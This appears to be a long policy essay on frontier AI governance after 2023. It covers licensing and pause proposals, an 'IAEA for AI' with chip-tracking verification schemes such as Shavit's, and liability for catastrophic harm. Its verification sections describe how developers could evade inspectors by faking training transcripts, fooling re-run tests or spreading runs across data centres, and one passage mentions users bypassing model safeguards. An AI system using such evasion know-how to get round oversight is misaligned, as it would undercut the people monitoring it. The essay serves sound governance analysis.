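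Objections to those ties now come from the left as well. The Revolving Door Project wants the next Democratic administration to keep senior people from AI companies out of its AI policy jobs. If it succeeds, a change of president would not automatically restore the routes into government that existed in 2023.

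## Licensing and a pause: proposals that were drafted but not adopted

The 2023 executive order let the government collect information about frontier models but not block them. Several people, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed giving the government that power, and tens of thousands more had signed a letter asking for a pause.

### How a licence would work

Under a licensing rule, a company may not train or release certain models until a government agency gives permission. The law has to specify who must apply, what the agency examines and when it can refuse. Most safety rules let a company go ahead and punish it afterwards if it breaks them. Requiring permission first makes sense mainly when the possible harm is too large to compensate.

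*Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper that had offered 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold, described two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would resemble drug approval, because a developer would have to show that a model met safety standards before offering it widely. A development licence would come before training and might require a risk assessment and protection against theft. The paper described a use for both, because a thief can steal a model before its release and a company can use one internally without releasing it. American law already requires permission to develop a few dangerous things. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and laboratories that hold certain germs must register and accept inspections.

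The paper also gave examples of how restrictions could depend on a model's risk. A chatbot with a school-level knowledge of biology would face no extra restrictions. An assistant that could help create vaccines, but also predict which pathogens would escape them, could be released only with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on its users. If a model could design a new pathogen and order its manufacture by itself, the developer should keep it off the market and consider deleting it.

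### The versions of 2023

On 16 May Altman asked senators for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings. The agency could also revoke licences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar proposal soon afterwards. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Altman preferred a threshold based on capabilities to one based on computing power, but was reluctant to say which capabilities he meant when Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him. The law firm Pillsbury listed three Democrats and the Republican Lindsey Graham among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, written that week, described Altman's plan as not "ready for prime time".

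The economist Anton Korinek had already proposed such an agency in December 2021, with powers to set a threshold for oversight, demand impact assessments and act on the risks they revealed. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* recommended his blueprint in April 2023, and Korinek was a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July.

That paper was much more cautious than Altman. It presented licensing as one option, suitable only for the riskiest work and only where other rules seemed inadequate, and warned that licensing the models of the day could be excessive. It also listed what could go wrong:

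- The cost of compliance could slow innovation, including research on safety.
- Licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them.
- Officials could abuse the power to block a model.
- Regulators who depended on the companies' expertise could end up favouring them.
- Developers could move to countries with looser rules.

In September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law, which AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces. Its one paragraph on licensing named GPT-4 as an example, so unlike the other two versions, it clearly covered a model already on sale.

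| | Altman, May | *Frontier AI Regulation*, July | Blumenthal and Hawley, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Developers of very capable models | Those who widely release a frontier model, and perhaps those who train one | Developers of advanced general-purpose models, or of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition |
| Threshold | Capabilities, not yet defined | Dangerous capabilities, with 10^26 operations as one possible test | No figure |
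| What the agency examines | Compliance with safety standards | Risk assessments, outside scrutiny, security | Risk management, testing before release, data governance, incident reporting |
| Who may refuse | A new agency | Left open | A new independent body |
| Legal authority needed | Act of Congress | Act of Congress, in the United States | Act of Congress |

Blumenthal and Hawley could introduce a bill themselves but did not have one yet. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of the year. As late as August 2024, *Certified Safe* (2024) said no earlier work had set out a detailed approval scheme for AI and assessed whether it would work.

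Licensing was thus less ready in 2023 than its prominence suggested, so it is an imperfect test of whether preparation was enough. But the reporting duty, which began as a single clause in Matheny's testimony, needed much less drafting, because a statute for it already existed and nobody has to decide whether a report meets a standard.

Biden could not create a general licence that October because no statute authorised one. That doesn't explain why Congress never passed such a statute, even though senators of both parties were in favour. *Frontier AI Regulation* cited an April survey in which 70 percent of Americans supported approval before release.

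### What a model would have to fail

An official who refuses a licence needs a reason that will survive a challenge in court, and in 2023 there was no agreed test that could provide one. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged that methods for testing frontier models were at an early stage, and called for tests that relied less on the tester's judgement and strongly indicated real danger. It also acknowledged that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulation.

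Stanford HAI's November 2023 policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, made the same point about the phrase "dangerous capabilities", which it said was not easy to turn into a rule. It also warned that an AI super-regulator could duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies. It favored incident reports and outside audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about the risks first.

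In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell concluded that there were many reasons to think drug-style approval would suit frontier AI badly if applied simplistically. A drug is a definite product, but Carpenter noted that with AI it is hard to say what the regulated product is. He also pointed to deep uncertainty about the harms.

The Ada Lovelace Institute later argued that the power to refuse leads to good tests. This is a good reason to start with weak licensing powers and strengthen them over time, but it would not have helped a senator who had to write the grounds for refusal into a bill in 2023.

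### Who would get the licences

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the fullest case against licensing in June 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that a malicious developer could choose not to apply for a licence, so a government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. As training became cheaper, it would have to monitor more data centres, in cooperation with other governments.

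Kapoor and Narayanan cited evidence that training an image classifier to a fixed standard had become 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, with the cost halving about every 15 months. At the same rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million eight and a half years later. They concluded that licensing would provide a delay of a few years at most. People who expected dangerous models soon might have thought such a delay well worth having.

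They also argued that licences would leave a handful of companies in control of the technology. If thousands of applications relied on one model, they would share its security flaws, and employers using it might all reject the same job applicants. They thought a diverse group of academics, companies and charities would find the risks sooner. One reader commented that licensing would "cripple small businesses and empower big tech companies".

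This objection is weaker against a licence with a high threshold. Falcon, one of the best open models at the time, had trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, and Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost at under $1 million. Even at the chips' peak speed, that comes to about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of 10^26, so Falcon's developers would not have needed a licence under such a threshold. The senators' framework, however, set no numerical threshold and also covered facial recognition, which many small firms sell, so those firms had good reason to worry about it.

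The large companies also disagreed about licensing. Jack Clark of Anthropic publicly opposed it that June. When Altman next testified to Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that regulation must not slow American AI down, according to Fortune (2025). His 2023 support for licensing may have been sincere, but it did not last long enough to help a bill through Congress.

### Six months without anything beyond GPT-4

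The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause that would be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute stressed that other AI work could continue. The letter did not specify how to measure whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4 or how anyone would verify that training had stopped.

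Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) collected the first reactions to the letter. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, complained that it contained "no literal proposals". Arati Prabhakar, the White House science director, said of calls to pull the plug that she was "not sure there is a single plug". The AI researcher Andrew Ng thought only governments could stop every team, and that doing so would be terrible policy. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation said a pause would give China an advantage. The linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the AI industry, objected that the letter exaggerated what the models could do.

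*Policymaking in the Pause* followed on 12 April and partly answered Levie. It made seven recommendations, two of which amounted to a licence. Accredited outside auditors would have to certify powerful models before release, and developers would have to complete a risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of compute. Chips would carry software that could alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. But the paper did not explain how to carry out the pause, and it offered its recommendations "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call".

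A week later Senator Mike Rounds asked three witnesses about the letter at the hearing where Matheny proposed reporting thresholds. All three opposed a pause, Defense Daily reported. Matheny thought a verifiable international agreement would be "close to impossible". The other two, from the technology companies Palantir and Shift5, feared that the United States would lose its lead. Matheny later added that the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed time to improve their security before an adversary stole their models. His testimony gave officials who wanted to act that spring both an argument against a pause and an existing statute that would support a reporting rule.

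Many people who took catastrophic risk seriously also thought a pause was premature. None of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas was a general pause. Karnofsky would have chosen a worldwide one. In *We're Not Ready*, he said that a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even with weak enforcement and no international agreement, but that a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to overturn it. He held both views with little confidence, but Trump did later revoke Biden's executive order on AI.

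By September the letter's signatories were calling for regulation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). On 25 October, five days before Biden signed his order, the institute and the youth group Encode Justice published another letter, "AI Licensing for a Better Future". By then the campaign for a pause was also backing licensing, although the licensing proposal was not ready.

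The demand to stop has since grown. A 2025 statement from the institute calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures, about four times as many as the 2023 letter, but no government has adopted it. Among leading developers, Anthropic has come closest to the original request with its delay of November 2026, which applies only to Anthropic and may last only six weeks.

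### "Just like an FDA drug"

The idea of approving AI models before release came up again at the White House in May 2026, after alarm over Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On 4 May, Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) reported that officials had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about plans that might include a government review of new models. Two days later, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that models that could create vulnerabilities should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release (Claims Journal, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) reported that Hassett wanted every laboratory to go through the process.

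By the planned signing on 21 May, the proposal had shrunk to a voluntary review. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington, according to Lawfare. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Newsday). He signed Executive Order 14409 without a ceremony on 2 June. His adviser David Sacks said the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026). In July, another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, also ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

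This second attempt is a better test than the first of whether preparation helps a proposal succeed. Researchers had spent three more years on approval schemes and tests, the government had a body that could run the reviews, and a senior official had publicly endorsed the idea. The proposal still lasted less than a month against industry's objections.

Events that same summer also showed that the executive branch can stop a model without a licensing law. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline entirely for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). The department presumably used its export powers, which the unsigned 2023 licensing memo had suggested as one basis for licences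 and Muehlhauser had also wanted to apply to frontier models. The lack of a new statute may therefore have been less of an obstacle in 2023 than it seemed. But the order came after release and applied to one company, so it gave other developers no standard to meet before releasing a model.

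## International inspection and the calls for an IAEA for AI

A country that paused or licensed frontier AI on its own in 2023 would have had little way to check whether its rivals were doing the same. Arms-control specialists call this verification. The body best known for it is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Several prominent people called for an IAEA for AI in mid-2023, but they wanted different things, and none had a detailed design.

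### Who called for an agency

On 22 May 2023, six days after Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, he and two of his co-founders proposed an international agency in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI systems might surpass experts in most fields within ten years, and that the world would then probably need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a threshold of capability or compute. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and limit how widely a developer deployed a model. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of its likely rules, and individual countries could follow. The proposal exempted models well below superintelligence, so the agency would not have regulated the products OpenAI was then selling.

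António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the comparison three weeks later. According to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023), he favoured an agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy is today" and planned an advisory body to prepare options. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that the advisory body would help keep AI governance in line with human rights and the common good. His interest was broader than that of OpenAI's founders, who wanted their agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave to individual countries questions such as what an AI may say.

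In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield later counted the Pope and several states and academics among the supporters of an IAEA for AI. He regretted that nobody had offered a "substantive positive proposal" at the time.

OpenAI's version was more ambitious in one respect than the IAEA, which cannot stop a country from building something. When the IAEA finds a violation, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which may or may not act.

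### How the IAEA works

The first American proposals, in 1946, went further and would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for bombs and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that researchers mostly treat the plan's failure as a warning. One of those works concluded that the Soviet Union had rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

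Governments did not found the IAEA until 1957, and they also gave it the task of spreading peaceful nuclear technology. Its early checks, called safeguards, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. It began inspecting all the nuclear material in a country in the 1970s, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the treaty's bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful technology with countries that accepted inspection.

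Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains how the checks work. A country declares the amount and location of all its nuclear material. Inspectors regularly visit the declared sites, measure the material and compare the buildings with the declared layout. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits. Much of this is bookkeeping:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

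If more is missing than measurement error can explain, the country has to account for it. The agency's benchmark for plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb.

The IAEA cannot find undeclared factories through bookkeeping, so it depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services to find them. Its system originally concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system considerably. Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened version, but he also knew of only a few serious attempts to cheat it, which makes its record less impressive.

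### What an AI inspector could count

The comparison works well for the machinery of AI and badly for what the machinery produces.

| Nuclear inspection | Closest equivalent in AI | What an inspector could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | Their number and owners, if someone has tracked them since the factory |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre | Its size and power use |
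| Enriching uranium to weapons grade | Prohibited training run | Little from looking at the machines, though logs or a partial re-run might reveal it |
| Finished bomb | Trained weights | Almost nothing, once someone has copied them |
| Bomb design | Algorithms | Almost nothing |

Chips may be easier to control at the source than nuclear equipment. Belfield pointed out that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

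Inspection becomes difficult once the chips are running. The same centrifuges can make fuel for a reactor or uranium for a bomb, but an inspector can measure how enriched a sample is. A chip that has trained a harmless chatbot looks the same as one that has trained a tool for cyberattacks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argued that test results pose a related problem, because nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards, and there is no comparable way to tell whether an AI system will do harm before it does.

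Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1957. By contrast, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a July 2023 paper by Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and others, cited estimates that the cost of training a model to a given standard fell about tenfold every two years. A fixed compute limit in a treaty would therefore go out of date, and each time it was lowered, more data centres would come under inspection.

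Copying is an even bigger problem for inspectors. A country needs more plutonium for every bomb, but a developer can copy a model's weights at almost no cost. Inspectors therefore have to catch a prohibited training run before the weights leave the developer's facility, because any copy they find afterwards may be one of many.

### What governments could have used in 2023

Officials had no workable treaty to draw on that spring. Muehlhauser had left global agreements off his list for that reason. Matheny, who doubted that anyone could negotiate a verifiable pause, preferred to delay China's access to advanced chips through export controls, as Defense Daily reported. The July reading list, which had so little on international agreements, put Baker's nuclear study first. Even in August, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) observed that people calling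 for international governance seemed to have "only nascent ideas" about what would work.

The most detailed technical design was Shavit's paper of March 2023, which supplied one of the early figures near the American compute threshold. His scheme would let one government check another's training runs without seeing its data or models:

1. Chip factories give every advanced chip a permanent number, and governments keep a directory of who owns each one.
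2. At random moments, software built into the chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip stores a hash that would expose any later change to it. The timing is random so that the developer cannot swap in fake weights just before a recording.
3. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of each run, with its settings, its data in order and intermediate versions of the weights.
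4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their numbers, read the stored hashes and look for physical tampering. A developer that does not want inspectors in its data centre can send the chips to a neutral site.
5. The developer produces the transcript that explains each recorded set of weights. On a cluster that both sides trust, they re-run short stretches of the training and see whether the results match.
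6. The same cluster checks the transcript against the agreed rules, such as a limit on total operations or a ban on certain training data. The inspectors learn whether the run complied but do not see the data.

Inspectors would need to find only one chip from a prohibited run. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and spreads a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations over a year. At full speed, the run needs about 4,030 chips, or 4.03 percent of the total. If each chip records its weights every ten days on average, the chance that it has done so at least once in the past 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95 percent. The chance that a randomly chosen chip exposes the run is therefore:

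*q* = 0.0403 × 0.95 ≈ 0.038

To have a 90 percent chance of catching the run, the inspectors need *n* chips, where:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* ≥ 0.9, so *n* ≥ log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − *q*) ≈ 59

Shavit's unrounded figures give 60 chips a year, or five a month. In his estimates for other cases, the inspection work grows quickly as the training runs get smaller.

| Size of the run, in operations | Inspections a year if the developer owns 100,000 chips | If it owns 10 million |
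|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a world inspectorate would need to catch a training run of about 10^25 operations. He assumed that the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that an inspector could check 1,000 chips a year. He arrived at about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Doubling the world's stock of chips would roughly double the number of inspectors needed.

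These numbers depend on every step working, and some did not. Nobody had a proven way to detect a faked transcript, and researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the re-running test. Software could not reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to stay outside the scheme. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Weights recorded before a run passes the limit cannot prove a violation, so Shavit guaranteed detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. He presented the scheme as a list of problems to solve and did not claim it was ready to use.

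Baker, then at Stanford, thought preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to ones nuclear negotiators had overcome. Companies would worry about revealing the locations of their data centres, but the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. His rough calculation put the direct cost of inspecting large data centres at or below what states had accepted for nuclear inspections. He found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems had grown out of weaker ones, and recommended starting with a limited system that governments could expand quickly if they wanted to. He conceded that governments cared less about AI security than about nuclear weapons and would probably accept less inconvenience for it.

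### Inspecting companies or certifying countries

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* described a range of ways an international organisation might do the checking, from self-reporting by countries, through reviews of each country's regulation, to IAEA-style inspections of large data centres. More intrusive checks would be harder to agree on, since governments would fear cheating by others and the loss of their own secrets. Negotiators had agreed on inspections for chemical weapons but not for biological ones. The paper also warned that international standards take a long time to write, and that billions of people already used AI in some form, so an agency would struggle to decide which systems to leave alone.

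A month later, Trager and colleagues chose the middle of that range. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or projects, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization reviews how countries regulate aviation. National regulators would deal with the companies, so no foreign inspector would need to enter a leading laboratory. Members would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. To keep its certificate, a country would have to enforce these trade rules against others. Members would therefore punish violators by default, whereas most international agreements require members to act together after each violation.

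The scheme covered only civilian AI because the co-authors expected military arms control to be much slower. A government could therefore have kept its certificate while building a dangerous system for its armed forces. Still, the scheme was the most practical institutional design of 2023. Two of the paper's twelve co-authors worked at Microsoft, though they did not speak for the company. The paper recommended using a global summit to set milestones, with agreement on the structure within six months, but the Bletchley summit two months later set no milestones.

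### Verification research since 2023

Researchers have since done much of the missing work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued that access for inspectors could often make up for immature verification technology. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none were removed. They favoured tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because developers were learning to spread one training run over many sites.

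They also described compute accounting, an equivalent of the IAEA's bookkeeping. A data centre records what its chips have done, inspectors check the records, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. At peak speed, an H100 would need about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, and a data centre with 100,000 of them supplies 876 million chip-hours a year. A prohibited run could fit into only about 3 percent of that time, so inspectors would have to account for about 97 percent. If ten such data centres shared the run, each would have to hide only 0.3 percent of its chip-hours.

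A simpler method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Training requires chips to constantly exchange large amounts of data, while answering users' questions mostly requires sending text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only a slow one to the outside. The group could then run a finished model but would be nearly useless for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart thought this needed only minor changes to existing technology.

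They also described a secure processor beside each AI chip that could record the chip's memory or control which other chips it connected to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Most of the other methods still needed years of research.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found six largely independent ways to check both what a country declares and whether it is hiding data centres.

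| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of what it runs | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place, and trusted machines re-run samples | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted clusters |
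| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Depends on how well people lie |
| Intelligence agencies | Spying, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. The technical methods could probably still be evaded until engineers made substantial progress on many problems. Three of the five co-authors worked at RAND, whose president, Matheny, had been doubtful in April 2023. They were more hopeful than he was, but their findings mostly support his judgement of what was possible at the time.

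Reliable verification would also not guarantee that the rule being verified was sensible. Baker and colleagues noted that inspectors might prove a model had stayed under a compute limit or passed a test without showing that it was safe. They warned that a powerful monitoring system could expose secrets or concentrate power, and suggested requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

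Other papers set out the agreements that such methods would support. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposed borrowing the nuclear division of labour, in which a treaty contains the commitments and an agency checks that they are kept. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is much stricter and reads like a treaty, with numbered articles and notes. It would ban large-scale training but let people keep using existing services such as ChatGPT. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. That rule avoids some of the unsolved technical problems, but it would place an enormous burden on any country with many chips.

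Belfield's plan of September 2024 was more gradual. The network of AI safety institutes would agree on testing methods, the AI summits would turn them into common safeguards, and an International AI Agency would eventually monitor compliance and try out data-centre inspections. Only countries with certified regulation would be allowed to import the most advanced chips. The next summit, in Paris, set no risk thresholds, which was an early setback for the plan.

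### Is an agreement feasible?

Scher and Thiergart concluded that, with enough political will, countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed the agreements very soon. Political will is a large condition, and most of the remaining disagreement is about it.

Belfield answered three common objections to an IAEA for AI. The first was that governments did not agree on the danger as they had about nuclear weapons. He replied that the major powers already agreed frontier AI might threaten national security, and that tests of new models would settle more of the argument. The second was that software was intangible. He answered that training was not, since it needed vast and expensive equipment. This is convincing for the largest training runs but does not address copied weights. The third was that the IAEA itself was a failure, but he thought most assessments contradicted this.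 He also acknowledged that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to train across scattered sites.

Nuclear history gives the pessimists some support. One of the works Hatz reviewed argued that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. It described a similar agreement on AI as unlikely until the major powers saw a common benefit in restraint. Hatz defended the nuclear comparison partly because it shows what will not work for AI.

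Baker and colleagues thought a shock, such as a terrorist attack that used AI or a narrowly avoided crisis, could change governments' minds. Even the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated fairly quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Earlier research and trials would determine whether governments then had tested technology to choose from or only a few early ideas. Friedman made the same argument for keeping ideas available, but here it applies to hardware that takes years to build.

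Several people close to nuclear policy remain unconvinced. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, opposed global control of AI in a July 2026 interview, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reported that Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thought an AI version of the agency was unlikely because governments would struggle to control the technology's spread.

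The advisory body that Guterres had promised in 2023 did not recommend an inspection agency in its final report of September 2024, but it thought governments might need one with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious. It put more weight on shared scientific assessment, which led to the UN's scientific panel on AI.

Calls for something stronger returned in 2026. In September, AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that AI looked likely to dominate that month's meetings of world leaders. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted independent oversight, credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, and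 more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown in AI, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to go ahead at full speed. Participants at the summit in Barbados also asked for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But the summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's capacity to use and develop AI.

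## Liability for catastrophic harm

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, already applied to AI companies in 2023. Governments have to create inspectorates and licences, but courts extend tort law, the general law of harm, to new technologies without a new statute. Nobody had settled, however, how tort law would apply to a disaster.

None of the main texts of 2023 dealt with liability for catastrophic harm. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contains no rule on who pays when a model causes harm. Its closest passages are a reminder that using AI does not excuse anyone from existing legal obligations, and a suggestion that regulators clarify how far companies must check the AI services they buy. The eight promises companies made to the White House, the eleven actions in the G7 code, and the Bletchley Declaration do not mention compensation.

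The voluntary texts may still matter in court. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explained in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that judges usually treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. If a developer promised to red-team a model and did not, plaintiffs could use that failure against it. They would first have to learn of it, and Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues complained in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that many developers reveal too little about their testing and safety measures.

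### Three rules, and how a disaster strains them

Under *negligence*, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under *strict liability*, the company pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbour's dog that gets through a well-built fence and damages a car. American courts also apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. *Product liability* covers defective products and combines negligence and strict liability in proportions that vary between American states. Most states have not decided whether software is a product.

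| | What the victim must show | Where it falls short in a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness, and harm that resulted from it | The evidence is inside the company. Purely financial losses mostly do not count |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Harm that resulted from the activity | Courts rarely add activities to the list, and seldom apply the rule to things a company has already sold |
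| Product liability | A defect, and harm that resulted from it | It probably does not cover stolen models, models used only inside the company, or many free downloads |

Causation is hard to prove under all three. If criminals attack a hospital using a model they downloaded, the victims may never learn which model it was. A company that offers the same model only through its own website keeps logs that could show it was used in the attack. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that this rewards companies for making models downloadable, which is the riskier way to release them.

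The second problem is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagined a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion disaster and had a choice of three safety programmes. For each programme, the table adds its cost to the expected loss, which is the chance of disaster multiplied by the loss, assuming strict liability.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to everyone |
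|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer does best with the basic programme, but society as a whole does best with the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan argued that a negligence rule gives better incentives because a careful company can hope to avoid paying damages. His figures support this only if the court doesn't require too much care. If a court accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million and owe no damages, which is better than losing $60 million. If the court required the comprehensive programme, the developer would still save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

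In the worst cases, nobody is left to sue or no court is working, so the threat of a lawsuit has no effect.

### What had been drafted by the end of 2023

The European Commission proposed the most complete text, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Once a victim had proved a fault, courts could have presumed that the fault led to the system's harmful output. The Commission had ordinary harms in mind, such as a recruitment program unfairly rejecting an applicant. The proposal would have made causation easier to prove, but it had no provision for damages that exceeded a company's assets.

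Muehlhauser briefly discussed liability as the eleventh of his twelve ideas. He wanted clearer rules for physical and financial harm, including harm resulting from careless security, and a framework for models that take actions themselves. He did not choose between negligence and strict liability. Tyler Cowen objected in one sentence to making suppliers of general-purpose technology liable in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety*, and said he hoped to write more soon.

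In one paragraph of their September 2023 framework, Blumenthal and Hawley called for letting an oversight body and private citizens take AI companies to court over breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other recognised harms. They also called on Congress to clarify that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. The paragraph set no standard of care and did not address insurance or losses that would bankrupt a developer.

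A 2016 proposal by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer was in some ways closer to a working rule. He argued that strict liability should ordinarily apply to AI that a specialised agency had not certified as safe. Companies could still have released uncertified systems. The scheme lacked the agency and safety test it needed, as did the licensing proposals of 2023.

None of these was close to being a usable rule for catastrophic harm. The European text, which was the closest to becoming law, had the least to do with such harm.

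### Pricing a disaster into a near miss

In 2024, Weil proposed a detailed theory in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, under which developers would pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. According to his summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, the article took about six months to research and write, so he was probably working on it while governments were drafting their texts of October 2023.

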